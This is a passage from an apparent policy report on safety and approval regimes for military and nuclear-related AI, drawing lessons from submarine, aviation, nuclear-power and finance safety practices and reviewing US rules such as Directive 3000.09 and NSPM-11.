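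Finding suitable members would be another problem. More than 60 people discussed AI and nuclear risk at the February 2026 roundtable behind the Federation of American Scientists report. They repeatedly observed that policymakers often don't understand the models and AI developers often don't understand nuclear operations. A study group would need both kinds of expertise. Many of the people who know a commercial model best work for the company that sells it, so they could brief the group but shouldn't vote. Hays adds that company secrecy and excessive classification make independent audits harder. The group would therefore need a contractual right to test the model before the Pentagon bought it.

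### Isolation and fixed designs

A nuclear warhead is safest when almost nothing can reach it, so guards and fences keep people away and strong links keep electricity out. An AI warning tool can't be isolated this way because it needs a constant supply of outside data. The military can disconnect it from the public internet, but an adversary could still feed it a deceptive signal through the sensors. Hays notes that replacing old analogue NC3 equipment with digital systems creates new openings for cyberattacks, so even the isolation that now exists may weaken.

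Warheads also change slowly, so a review every five years is reasonable. A supplier that updated an AI model every month would release 60 versions between reviews. The manual does require the services to recertify software after any change that could degrade nuclear surety. Engineers can often show that a small change to ordinary software affects only one function, but retraining a neural network can alter its behaviour almost anywhere. On a strict reading of the rule, nearly every new version would need recertification.

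The air force could avoid this by freezing the model. A fixed network on a dedicated computer is about as stable as any other software, and reviewers would at least know that the version in use was the one they had tested. But a frozen model goes out of date as adversaries build new missiles, and leaving the surrounding software unpatched would make the system easier to hack. A workable compromise would be to update the model rarely, run each new version alongside the old one without letting it raise alarms, and recertify it before the switch. Security patches that don't touch the model could go through a faster review.

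Recertification would be slow and expensive, so it is easier to justify for missile warning than for a tool that orders spare parts. It suits AI only if the military is willing to go without the newest model.

### A genuine order based on a false warning

Surety, like the numerical limits on accidental detonation, does little to stop a launch that a president orders because of a false warning. The codes are correct, so the crews authenticate the order and the locks open.

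The second surety standard forbids launches without a proper order, and this launch has one. Study groups check how crews confirm that an order is authentic, but not whether the president had good reason to give it. The requirement that weapons always work makes the mistaken launch more likely to succeed.

The warning tool might not fall within the surety programme. The Department of Defense defines a nuclear weapon system as a weapon and its means of delivery, along with the supporting equipment, people and procedures. Software that interprets satellite data doesn't clearly fit that definition. A separate, classified directive covers the safety of nuclear command and control, so stricter rules may exist that outsiders can't examine.

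Surety's methods are still useful here, even though its existing rules offer little protection. The Energy Department wants the first safeguard to act as early as practical in an accident and the second as late as possible. Against a false warning, the early safeguard could be a sensor channel that shares no software with the AI tool. The late one could be nuclear forces that can survive an attack, which would let the president wait for proof.

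Hays thinks AI could also help by making warning data clearer, which would give the president time to consult more people. Warning of an intercontinental attack may come only 15 to 30 minutes ahead, so a few extra minutes would matter. Participants in the roundtable worried that faster systems would instead lead everyone to decide faster. One panellist argued that slow human channels, such as diplomacy, can help calm a crisis. Either outcome is possible. There would be pressure to act in a crisis, so the time saved will go to deliberation only if the procedures reserve it for that.

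### Which uses are riskiest?

The roundtable did not settle whether AI would make nuclear forces safer or more dangerous. Its report recommends specifying the function, the system and the human role before judging the risk. Hays sorts possible uses in a similar way:

| Risk | Examples from Hays |
|---|---|
| High | AI carries out a strike without human authorisation, or opaque models drive threat assessments and decisions to launch on warning |
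| Medium | AI reroutes communications and leaves out a key decision-maker, or filters what commanders see |
| Low | AI predicts maintenance needs, checks sensors for faults or runs training exercises |

Early warning is the most disputed case. Long argues that the risk of an AI false alarm is probably modest compared with the existing risk, since today's system is already highly automated. Roundtable participants thought that using AI to combine data from early-warning sites could make accidental errors more likely. Long gives no error rates, and the comparison depends heavily on the design. Starting with a tool that only checks each sensor for faults is much safer than starting with one that merges their data, because officers can still compare the sensors' readings themselves.

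A low-risk tool may become a high-risk one through a series of small changes. Long describes how this could happen to the president's "Black Book", a binder of reference material on nuclear decisions. Staff might first put the same pages on a tablet, then add links to databases, then suggestions about what the president might want to know, and finally recommended courses of action. The last version could influence whether the president launches nuclear weapons.

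To prevent this, the Federation of American Scientists proposes "firebreaks", under which a tool could not move from a support job to a more sensitive one without a new review, new tests and fresh authorisation. This resembles the recertification that surety already requires, but a change of use would trigger it even if the software stayed the same. The federation also proposes testing the whole team of people and software under realistic conditions and setting explicit limits on AI in nuclear decisions. These proposals are options for discussion, and individual participants did not necessarily endorse them.

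Hays also puts resilience ahead of speed and wants systems that commanders can understand and independent testers can audit. For a president's adviser, Hays suggests a display that shows the trade-offs between several scenarios, including diplomatic ones, instead of a choice between launching and not launching. That would address one weakness in the wargames, where models seldom offered a way to back down. People would still need to check that the scenarios were accurate.

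### The fail-safe review

According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *The Fail-Safe Review*, Congress ordered an independent committee review of nuclear weapons, NC3 and the systems that warn of an attack in December 2021. The committee was to look for safeguards against unauthorised, accidental or mistaken use of the weapons, including use after a false warning, which is a case that ordinary surety largely does not cover.

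The committee finished in 2024, and Congress received a briefing. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *U.S. Nuclear Policies for a Safer World* describes the review but none of its findings. Some secrecy is unavoidable, since a list of weaknesses in the warning system would help an attacker. But without even a summary, outsiders can't tell whether the committee examined AI closely or whether the Pentagon has acted on its advice.

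Other nuclear states could do the same without a treaty or inspections. The European Leadership Network's *Global nuclear fail-safe meeting summaries and related documents* describes workshops on the idea with non-governmental partners in China, India, Pakistan, France and the United Kingdom. Such reviews are easier than arms control because each government can examine its own systems and keep the results private. But rivals then get no evidence that the country's warning systems have become safer.

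Berghofer (2025), in *Guarding the unthinkable*, argues that fail-safe reviews should be regular. The previous American review, chaired by former ambassador Jeane Kirkpatrick, took place in the early 1990s. The United States reviews each nuclear weapon system at least every five years, but it waited about three decades between fail-safe reviews of the wider system that warns the president and carries the orders. If that system comes to include AI tools, another three-decade gap would span many generations of software.

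## Which practices carry over from submarines, aviation, nuclear power and finance?

Serious failures in submarines, airliners, reactors and stock exchanges forced changes in how people run them. Many of the changes worked, and some have track records going back decades. But they depend on conditions in their own industries, such as submarine designs that change slowly or someone with the power to close a stock exchange, and some of those conditions don't hold for military AI.

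### SUBSAFE and the loss of Thresher

USS Thresher, the first of a new class of nuclear submarines, sank during a deep test dive on 10 April 1963 with 129 people aboard. Nobody knows exactly why, but Sullivan (2003), in *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan*, gave Congress the Navy's best guess. A pipe joint probably failed and flooded the engine room, and salt water on the electrical equipment shut down the reactor. When the crew tried to blow the water out of the ballast tanks, ice blocked the air pipes.

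The Navy had some warning before Thresher sank. During the submarine's last shipyard visit, inspectors used ultrasound to test 145 of its roughly 3,000 brazed joints, on condition that the tests didn't delay the ship. About 14 per cent were substandard. At that rate, the whole submarine would have had more than 400 bad joints.

Within two months the Navy had created its submarine safety programme, SUBSAFE. It covers only keeping water out and getting the submarine back to the surface if water gets in. Other programmes deal with fire, weapons and the reactor. Engineers draw a boundary around the parts that matter for this purpose, and anyone who works on those parts must leave signed records, such as weld forms and test results. The Navy calls these records objective quality evidence and won't certify a submarine without them, "no matter who did the work or how well it was done".

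Three offices divide the responsibility. A programme manager looks after cost and schedule. A separate technical authority sets the standards and decides on exceptions, so a manager who is running late can't waive an inspection. A safety office audits the work. Any of the three can stop certification until a problem is resolved.

Between 1915 and 1963 the Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat, about one every three years. Since then it has lost one, compared with about 20 at the old rate. That submarine, USS Scorpion, sank in 1968 and did not have SUBSAFE certification. The Naval Sea Systems Command (NAVSEA, 2025) reports that no certified submarine has ever sunk. Submarines also improved in other ways, so SUBSAFE doesn't explain the whole difference, but the difference is large enough to suggest that it helped.

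It is harder to say which part of SUBSAFE made it succeed. The independent safety office dates only from 1985, so it can't explain the programme's success in its first two decades. The Navy strengthened its oversight in the mid-1980s because reviewers found that past success had made people complacent and that they had begun treating standards as goals rather than requirements. NASA (2003) found that the Navy's separate reactor programme needed no safety office, because safety was part of everyone's job and technical managers had to agree to critical decisions. Both programmes let engineers block a programme manager's decisions.

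An air force could copy the Navy's record-keeping for a missile-warning tool. Each version would come with signed records of its training data, its tests and every later change, and the air force would not put a version into service without them, however well it did in demonstrations. These records would give less assurance than the Navy's, because inspectors can use ultrasound to check whether a joint is sound, but nobody has an equivalent inspection for a neural network. The records would prove that the developers had run the agreed tests, but not that those tests were enough.

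### Checking software in proportion to the danger

Aviation sorts software by the harm its failure could cause. Under the industry standard DO-178C, level A is for software whose failure could bring down an aircraft, and level E is for software with no effect on safety. Developers must meet 71 objectives for level A, 26 for level D and none for level E. For level A, they must trace every requirement to the code that carries it out and show that their tests exercise every decision in that code. For many of the objectives, someone other than the developer must check the work.

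Careful checking removes most errors but not all. Paul Scharre, who led the drafting of the Pentagon's first directive on autonomous weapons, writes in CNAS's *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* that software averages 15 to 50 errors per 1,000 lines, which rigorous testing can sometimes cut to between 0.1 and 0.5. The F-35 fighter has more than 20 million lines of code, so even at the lower rates it would contain 2,000 to 10,000 errors.

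The method works much better for the ordinary software around an AI model than for the model itself. A neural network's code contains few decisions, so a handful of tests can meet the coverage objective without showing how the network classifies anything.

Another weakness of assurance levels is that engineers set them by judging how bad a failure would be, and that judgement can depend on how they expect pilots to respond. Boeing assumed that 737 MAX pilots would recognise and correct an unintended activation of MCAS, software that could push the aircraft's nose down. Two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) reports that American investigators found the pilots' responses did not match the assumptions behind Boeing's hazard classifications. A military developer makes the same kind of assumption by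 putting an AI tool in a lower category because "the operator will catch it".

### Protecting people who report near misses

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Dulles airport, near Washington, and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached the pilots at TWA.

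The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded by funding a confidential reporting system, which opened in 1976. Pilots send their reports to NASA, which has no power to punish them and removes their names. If a pilot unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it within ten days, the FAA will generally not impose a penalty. This protection does not cover crimes or accidents. The system has collected more than two million reports.

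The value of incident reporting depends on what people write down. The day before the first 737 MAX crash, the same aircraft had the same fault, and a different crew managed to land it. Their written report left out important details, and the airline put the aircraft back into service the next morning.

*High reliability orgs and AI companies*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, suggests that reporting is one of the few practices likely to carry over to AI developers. It argues that most of aviation's other practices depend on the activity being understood well enough for people to write useful checklists. Importing them where they don't fit could teach staff to ignore rules.

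Military users of AI have plenty of near misses to report, such as when an analyst almost approves a target before noticing the playground next to it. Analysts who expect to be punished for reporting a near miss will keep quiet, so any repository of military AI incidents would need similar protection for people who report, except in cases of deliberate war crimes. Secrecy will still limit the benefit. Airlines share what they learn because they all fly into the same airports, but an army has good reason to hide its software's mistakes from an enemy who could exploit them.

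### Safety cases and independent regulators

A British company that wants to run a nuclear reactor must follow a list of rules and also write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the reactor is acceptably safe for its stated use and setting. The Office for Nuclear Regulation, which is independent of the company, can refuse permission to operate. The Ministry of Defence also requires safety cases for its equipment.

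For the missile-warning tool, the main claim might be that a false track will not reach national leaders as a confirmed attack. Smaller claims would support it: the radar and satellites use separate software, the crews catch a stated share of planted errors, and the tool shows clearly when it has stopped working. Each would need its own evidence. If an engineer found that the radar and satellite software shared a component, everyone could see which claim had failed and what depended on it.

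The words "stated use and setting" matter a great deal for AI because, as the AI Now Institute's *Safety and War* points out, nobody can usefully assess these systems in the abstract. A company's argument that its chatbot is safe for the public is therefore little evidence that the same model is safe for ranking targets. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) accuses AI developers of borrowing terms such as "safety case" and "red-teaming" without the demanding engineering behind them.

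Traditional safety cases can also lack substance. On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire after refuelling in the air over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the aircraft's recent safety case had left about 40 per cent of the hazards open and another 30 per cent unclassified. People had assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for some 30 years, and the independent adviser had approved the safety case without checking it properly.

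The government then set up a Military Aviation Authority, separate from the commands that fly the aircraft. It is probably the closest model for a regulator of military AI. Because it is still part of the Ministry of Defence, it is less independent than a civil nuclear regulator, but an outside body would struggle to get the secret data it needed. Any regulator must be able to reject a bad safety case, because otherwise the developer has little reason to write an honest one.

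### Trading halts and kill switches

On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones share index fell nearly 10 per cent in minutes. An automated program had made a sale in 20 minutes that would normally have taken several hours, and high-speed trading programs reacted to it and to each other. Researchers and prosecutors still dispute how much each factor contributed. The Chicago exchange's software stopped the fall in the main futures contract by pausing trading for five seconds. Buyers then returned and prices recovered.

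American exchanges now pause trading in a stock for five minutes if its price stays at the edge of a permitted band for 15 seconds. They halt the whole market if the S&P 500 index falls 7 per cent in a day. Scharre notes that automatic halts took effect more than 1,000 times on one day in August 2015.

A badly designed halt can worsen a crisis. In January 2016 China introduced a rule that closed its stock markets for the rest of the day if prices fell by 7 per cent. Traders rushed to sell before the market closed, which helped to push prices down to the limit, and regulators suspended the rule after four trading days. Two armies whose weapons paused automatically might create a similar rush if each side wanted to fire before the pause began.

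The larger difficulty is that an exchange can stop every trader at once, but war, as Scharre puts it, has no arbiter to call "time out". Rival states could agree on a pause in advance, but each would have to trust the other to keep to it under fire.

The loss at Knight Capital, a trading firm, is a more useful example because the failure and the remedy both lay within one organisation. On 1 August 2012 Knight introduced new trading software on seven of its eight servers. On the eighth, the change reactivated leftover code, which began buying high and selling low. Knight had no kill switch. In 45 minutes it made 4 million trades and lost a net $460 million, more than the $365 million in assets it had started the day with, according to AI and Faith, which retells the story from Scharre. Knight lost an average of about $170,000 a second, so an automatic cut-off at $10 million would have stopped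 the trading in about a minute.

An army can fit a cut-off to its own weapons without anyone else's consent. A drone might stop attacking after two strikes or 20 minutes unless a person renewed its permission. The limit should work without a radio link, because jamming may be the reason the drone is operating alone. An enemy could use decoys to make the drone waste its strikes or time, but a drone that has stopped attacking is usually much less dangerous than one that can't stop.

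### Finding unsafe commands

Most methods for analysing accidents are designed to find broken parts, so they can't fully explain the second Patriot shootdown of 2003. The launcher worked as its designers intended, but because the batteries were in automatic mode, an order to ready the launchers resulted in a missile being fired.

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed, is meant to catch such cases. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (Koessler and Schuett, 2023) describes it as working backwards from an undesired event to the ways controls might not have the desired effect. Analysts first list the losses they want to prevent. They then draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system and what information each controller gets back. For every command in the diagram, they ask how giving it, withholding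 it or mistiming it could be dangerous. They then work out why that might happen and add a constraint to prevent it.

Suppose an AI tool proposes buildings as targets, an analyst approves them and an aircrew carries out the strikes. The loss to prevent is a strike on civilians.

| Unsafe command | Example | Possible constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody gives a command that is needed | The analyst learns that families have moved in, but nobody tells the aircrew to cancel | The crew needs a fresh confirmation just before release |
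| Someone gives it in the wrong conditions | The analyst approves a former barracks that is now a school | The tool shows the date of its evidence and blocks approval if it is too old |
| It comes too early or too late | The analyst approves an empty building at noon, and the crew strikes at midnight when people are asleep inside | Approval expires after a set time |
| It stops too soon or lasts too long | A surveillance drone leaves ten minutes before the strike | The crew aborts if it loses the live picture |

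No component has to break in any of these examples. Analysts can assume that the tool might propose any building, so they don't have to understand the inside of the neural network. They do need to know how people actually plan strikes, including the shortcuts planners take when busy.

STPA produces no probability, so it can't show whether a system meets a numerical limit. Koessler and Schuett recommend risk matrices to AI companies more strongly than STPA. For a targeting tool, it makes more sense to favor STPA, because a matrix can only rank hazards that someone has already found.

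Fasano and Silva (2026), in *Managing the Development and Integration of AI-Based Mission Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, propose writing down what an underwater drone must never do and having separate software enforce those rules. Developers could then retrain the drone's main model without changing the rules, though they would still have to test the new version against them. So far this is only a proposed design. It should work well for rules that simple software can check, such as a boundary on a map. A rule against striking civilians is much harder to enforce, because the separate software would have to recognise civilians and might make the same mistakes as the main model.

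### Are some accidents inevitable?

The sociologist Charles Perrow doubted that better precautions could prevent every disaster. His main example was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Moisture from a leaking seal got into an unrelated system and shut off two pumps. Someone had left a valve in the backup cooling system closed, and a repair tag hid the light that would have shown this. A relief valve then stuck open, and its indicator failed too. All of this took 13 seconds. The operators needed eight minutes to find the closed valve and two hours and 20 minutes to find that the relief valve was open.

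Perrow argued that accidents are inevitable over a long enough period in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. Complexity lets parts affect each other in ways nobody foresaw, and tight coupling means one failure leads to the next before anyone can intervene. Extra safeguards may not help, because they add parts and therefore new interactions.

Scott Sagan found support for this in the history of American nuclear weapons. On 25 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off the sabotage alarm. The alarm was meant to protect the weapons, but it triggered alarms at other bases. At one in Wisconsin, faulty wiring set off the signal for war instead, and pilots of nuclear-armed fighters headed for the runway until an officer drove out and stopped them.

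Other researchers studied why some organisations that do dangerous work, such as aircraft carriers, air traffic control and nuclear power plants, had so few accidents. They concluded that good habits could keep even complex systems safe. *Machine Failing* (2024) lists several, including learning from failures, deferring to whoever knows most, and moving authority up or down the hierarchy to suit the situation. The Navy's nuclear carriers and submarines are among the best-known examples of these "high-reliability organisations".

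Accident records can't easily settle the argument, because Perrow's supporters can say that a system with 30 safe years has yet to have its accident, while the other side can say that an organisation whose system fails had stopped being reliable. *Machine Failing* also objects that both theories neglect how the military buys and develops software. The Patriot case supports this objection, since Hawley traced the logic of the system's automatic mode to a missile defence system from the 1970s, long before the 2003 crews joined the Army.

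Perrow's advice is the safer guide for nuclear warning. Carrier crews become reliable by landing aircraft thousands of times and correcting small mistakes, but nobody can practise a real nuclear crisis that way. Perrow's remedies, which don't depend on practice, are to redesign the system to leave more time between a warning and a response, or not to build its most dangerous part.

### Aegis and Patriot

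Scharre used the high-reliability idea to compare the American operators of two air defence systems, the Navy's ship-based Aegis and the Army's Patriot. The systems do much the same job, and both can fire with or without a person's approval. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita found that the two services used them very differently. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default for Patriot, and critics said that Patriot training relied on rote drills. On an Aegis ship, several qualified sailors help to identify an aircraft, even though the software could do it alone.

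Aegis crews also write and test the rules, called doctrines, that determine what the system may do automatically. According to a reader's notes on Scharre's book *Army of None*, this makes the operators a little like programmers, and SUBSAFE influenced the approach. A crew that wrote a rule is much less likely to forget what it does, as the Patriot officer may have forgotten in 2003.

After the Aegis cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people, the US Navy overhauled its training and adopted many high-reliability practices, according to AIhub's *Robust human organizations* (2019). Scharre concluded that only a high-reliability organisation can safely use an autonomous weapon.

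The comparison between Patriot and Aegis is only suggestive because the two systems had very different opportunities to fail. Patriot units in 2003 operated under heavy coalition air traffic. Aegis crews saw little air combat between the Vincennes disaster and late 2023, when the Houthis in Yemen began attacking ships in the Red Sea.

On the night of 21 December 2024, the Aegis cruiser Gettysburg fired at two American Super Hornets returning to their carrier. One missile destroyed the first aircraft after its crew ejected, and another passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the second. The ship's crew believed all friendly aircraft were already back. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) describes the Navy's investigation, which found that the equipment for identifying friendly aircraft had been failing for weeks and that the strike group had done almost nothing about it. The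 data link between ships and aircraft had also been unreliable. Someone radioed "Stop shooting at us", but the officer in charge of the watch did not order a cease-fire for almost five minutes.

U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) adds that the cruiser had trained too little with the rest of the group and that its crew lacked "forceful backup", the Navy's term for speaking up firmly when a superior is making a mistake. The two ships had spent nearly 60 per cent of their time at sea apart. Aircrew, upset that nobody seemed to be fixing the problem, later shared their accounts privately, and one account reached social media.

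The fleet's commander, Vice Admiral George Wikoff, wrote that he had failed to assess the total risk. People knew about most of the faults individually, but nobody had considered whether, together, they meant the ship should no longer be firing under the same rules. High reliability can evidently decline even in a service famous for it. An armed force that depends on high reliability should check that it still exists before each use, for example by barring automatic fire whenever the identification equipment is faulty or the crew hasn't recently trained with the aircraft overhead.

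### Conditions for transfer

Whether these practices would work for military AI depends largely on five conditions.

Old evidence stays valid when a design is stable. The Navy's reactor programme has relied for years on three main contractors and a few critical suppliers, whereas AI developers may release several models a year. The Diplomat's *Rickover's Ghost* (2025) asks whether the culture that created the safest submarine fleet can also build the smartest one. Freezing an AI model would restore some of the stability that keeps evidence valid.

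Engineers also need to know the operating envelope, the range of conditions a system will face. For a submarine, they can calculate the water pressure at its maximum depth. Even with conventional software, they sometimes miss an obvious condition. Eight F-22 fighters lost all their computer systems when they crossed the International Date Line on their first deployment to the Pacific. The envelope for a nuclear warning tool is harder to define because it includes a war that nobody has seen.

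Frequent feedback shows whether a precaution works. Airlines and financial exchanges get it daily, and so does an office that uses AI to predict when aircraft parts will wear out. But a nuclear warning crew gets almost no feedback about real attacks.

Past performance is a better guide to the future in these fields because they have no adversary. Sea water presses on all of a submarine's joints, whereas an enemy would search for a bad one. Finance is a partial exception because traders try to trick each other's programs, but regulators can punish them.

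Someone must also have the authority to stop work. SUBSAFE's engineers, nuclear regulators and stock exchanges have this authority, but the study groups that review American nuclear weapons can only recommend stopping.

In the table, "needs" means that a practice loses most of its value without the condition, and "helps" means that it works less well.

| Practice | Stable design | Known envelope | Frequent feedback | No adversary | Authority to stop | Use for military AI |
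|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SUBSAFE's evidence and separate authority | Needs | Needs | Helps | Helps | Needs | Good for frozen models |
| Aviation assurance levels | Needs | Needs | Helps | Helps | Needs | Good for the software around a model |
| Protected near-miss reporting | No | No | Needs | Helps | No | Good for tools in daily use |
| Safety case and regulator | Helps | Needs | Helps | Helps | Needs | Good for a narrow, stated use |
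| Market-wide halt | No | Helps | Helps | Helps | Needs | Poor unless rivals agree |
| Cut-off on one's own system | No | Helps | Helps | Helps | Needs | Good for most weapons |
| STPA | No | Helps | Helps | No | No | Good for finding hazards |
| High-reliability training | Helps | Helps | Needs | Helps | Needs | Good for crews that practise often |

These scores are judgements, and they depend on what the tool is used for. A tool that predicts worn-out parts meets nearly all the conditions, so an air force could borrow most of the practices in the table for it. For a nuclear warning tool, the air force can keep the design stable by freezing it, and the government can give someone the authority to disconnect it. But neither can remove the enemy or gain regular experience of nuclear attack, so the air force should start with STPA, which depends little on such experience or on the absence of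 an enemy.

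## What does the United States require before military AI is fielded?

The United States has no single approval process for military AI. A drone that picks its own targets usually needs approval from top Pentagon officials before full development and again before it enters service. Software that recommends the same targets to an analyst needs neither approval. The rules for both have been unsettled since 5 June 2026, when President Trump cancelled the main framework for advisory software and ordered a new version of the directive on weapons.

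### Which weapons need senior approval

The U.S. Department of Defense's rule for weapons is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The appropriate level varies with the weapon and the situation, according to a 2018 government paper. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) points out that, contrary to many news reports, the directive does not ban autonomous weapons. It also doesn't require a human in the loop, so an officer who understands what a drone will do and decides to send it out may be exercising enough judgment, even if nobody approves the individual strikes.

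Suppose the Army wants a drone that circles over a valley for an hour and destroys enemy air-defence radars. Whether it needs senior approval depends first on whether an operator or the drone selects the targets. If an operator picks three particular vehicles and the drone homes in on them, the directive classes the drone as semi-autonomous and exempts it from senior review. The operator may also pick a "specific target group", such as one formation of tanks, but a model of tank doesn't count as a group. An order to attack any radar of a certain type in the valley therefore leaves the selection to the drone, which makes it an autonomous weapon.

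Some autonomous weapons are also exempt from senior review. The largest exemption is for defending bases, or ships and vehicles with people aboard, against attacks that come very fast or in overwhelming numbers. An operator must supervise the weapon, and it may target equipment but not people. A similar exemption covers weapons that protect deployed drones. Weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as jamming, are exempt as well.

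The exemption for defence makes sense because nobody can approve every shot against a salvo of rockets. But it would probably also cover a Patriot battery guarding a base in automatic mode, and Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003. Exempt weapons still have to meet the directive's testing requirements and pass a legal review.

The Army's drone attacks enemy radars and doesn't defend a base, so none of these exemptions applies.

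The directive, the Pentagon's best-known AI rule, does not cover cyber weapons, unarmed vehicles, mines or anything that isn't a weapon system. It therefore doesn't apply to the missile-warning tool or to a language model that drafts options for a president. Several of the most plausible routes to catastrophe, such as false warnings, bad advice and cyber agents that spread, involve software the directive doesn't cover.

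### The two senior reviews

Three officials must approve the drone before formal development: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who is the country's second-highest military officer. The drone needs a second approval before fielding, when the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. At each stage, any one of the three can stop the drone by withholding approval.

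The first review is mostly about designs and plans, and the second is mostly about results.

| Subject | Before development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgement | The design allows for it | The equipment, training and procedures have demonstrated it |
| Failures | The design minimises their probability and consequences | Safeguards are in place, and someone monitors changes in the environment, data and use |
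| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests, including enemy action | Tests have assessed performance, and engineers have shown that they can quickly reprogram the weapon |
| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed the full review |
| AI principles | Plans exist to follow them | Deployment and use will follow them |

At the first review, the officials also check how the design protects people and objects that aren't targets, and whether the drone keeps to its limits. If it can't finish an attack within the time and area its commander intended, it must break off or ask an operator before continuing. For example, if it finds a radar a minute after its hour is up, it may not attack without asking. Knight Capital lacked a similar automatic cut-off in 2012. At the second review, the officials check that operators can understand the controls and know how to switch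 functions off.

The directive gives no figure for how safe the drone has to be. It calls for reducing unintended attacks "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives" and makes the research under secretary responsible for work on minimum thresholds of risk and reliability. For system safety it relies on MIL-STD-882E, in which a single death is enough for the highest severity class. The review criteria do not require the three officials to consider whether a mistaken strike could bring a nuclear power into the fighting.

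Approval covers only the weapon that the officials reviewed. Officials repeat both reviews if the algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change substantially. If the Army retrained the drone to attack artillery as well as radars, the new targets would probably require new approval. Retraining it to recognise the same radars more accurately is a harder case, because the directive doesn't define "substantially". A working group with members from the policy, legal, testing and other offices can advise on such cases.

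The Congressional Research Service says senior officials have not publicly confirmed whether the United States has developed lethal autonomous weapons. Outsiders therefore can't tell how many weapons have gone through the reviews, or whether reviewers have rejected any.

### Lawyers and testers

Every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon needs a legal review when an armed service plans to buy or modify it. Under the department's *Law of War Manual*, lawyers ask whether the weapon would cause needless suffering, whether it is inherently indiscriminate, and whether a treaty specifically bans it. They can answer these questions for most weapons from the design, but whether the Army's drone is inherently indiscriminate depends on how often it mistakes something else for a radar. The lawyers therefore need the testers' results, and new results after retraining.

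The legal review is also a poor check on catastrophic risk. An enemy radar is a lawful target, so a drone that hits only radars would pass easily. But if another nuclear power's forces were in the valley, the drone could destroy the radars that country uses to watch for incoming missiles.

Testing has two stages. In developmental testing, engineers check that the drone works as designed. In operational testing, ordinary troops use it in realistic conditions, and the directive requires those conditions to include an enemy who adapts. Testers might put out decoys, jam the drone's signals and park a civilian lorry next to a radar. They must also look for behaviour that nobody anticipated. A separate office under the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation approves the test plans for the largest programmes and judges whether the tests were rigorous enough.

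Even 300 realistic trials without a wrong target would show only that the drone's error rate was probably below 1 in 100, which is little reassurance for a weapon the Army might launch in the thousands.

After the first operational tests, any change to the software requires enough new testing to confirm that critical safety features still work. The directive also requires tests to show that the autonomy software can be "rapidly reprogrammed on new input data". Being able to fix a flaw quickly is useful, but a service that reprograms its drones every week has little time to learn how each version behaves.

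### Urgent need and notice to Congress

In cases of "urgent military need", any of the four officials involved in the reviews may ask the deputy secretary of defense for a waiver. A waiver removes the two senior reviews but not the separate duties to test the weapon and review its legality. The directive doesn't define urgent need or specify when a waiver expires.

According to the Congressional Research Service, the defence authorisation act for 2026 requires the department to notify Congress of any waiver. Earlier acts require it to notify Congress of changes to the directive within 30 days, and to report each year until the end of 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. These laws don't give Congress a veto, and the public may never see the reports.

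The department can speed up approval in other ways. In November 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a corrected version of a memo meant to shorten approvals for weapons that bring down drones (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

### The 2024 framework for other AI

Until June 2026, a second set of rules covered AI that isn't part of a weapon. President Biden signed National Security Memorandum 25 in October 2024. The accompanying *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* banned some uses and attached conditions to others.

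One ban prohibited agencies from using AI to remove the human in the loop from actions critical to informing or carrying out a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. Another prohibited them from using AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike unless there was rigorous testing and oversight by trained people. Most of the other bans protected civil liberties. For example, agencies could not use AI to track people solely because they had exercised their constitutional rights.

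"High-impact" uses were legal but needed extra safeguards. Broadly, a use was high-impact if the AI's output was a principal basis for a decision that could create serious risks to national security, safety or rights. Listed examples included identifying people in real time from biometric data alone for military action, and some malicious software that could spread autonomously. Agencies had to assess the risks and benefits, test the system in realistic conditions, train its operators, guard against automation bias and keep monitoring the system in use. An agency's chief AI officer could waive some of these requirements.

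The missile-warning tool would almost certainly have counted as high-impact. If an air force had let it send warnings to the president without an officer checking them, the framework would have banned that use. This made the framework a useful complement to Directive 3000.09, at least in principle. The framework was in force for less than two years, much of that time under an administration that opposed it, so there is little evidence of how well it worked.

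### What NSPM-11 changed

Trump replaced Memorandum 25 with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which rescinds the earlier memorandum "and associated guidance", including the framework. It says "undue bureaucracy" under earlier administrations slowed the adoption of AI.

Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the change as a shift from putting governance first to putting speed first. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), from the privacy group EPIC, is harsher and says the new memorandum, NSPM-11, only "pays lip service" to constitutional rights. But NSPM-11 keeps some general requirements. AI systems must be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, agencies must test them, and commanders remain accountable for respecting civil liberties. It also forbids using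 AI for censorship, ideological bias or unlawful surveillance. The public text has no list of high-impact uses and never mentions nuclear weapons, though Trump also ordered a classified annex.

The details were to follow in other documents:

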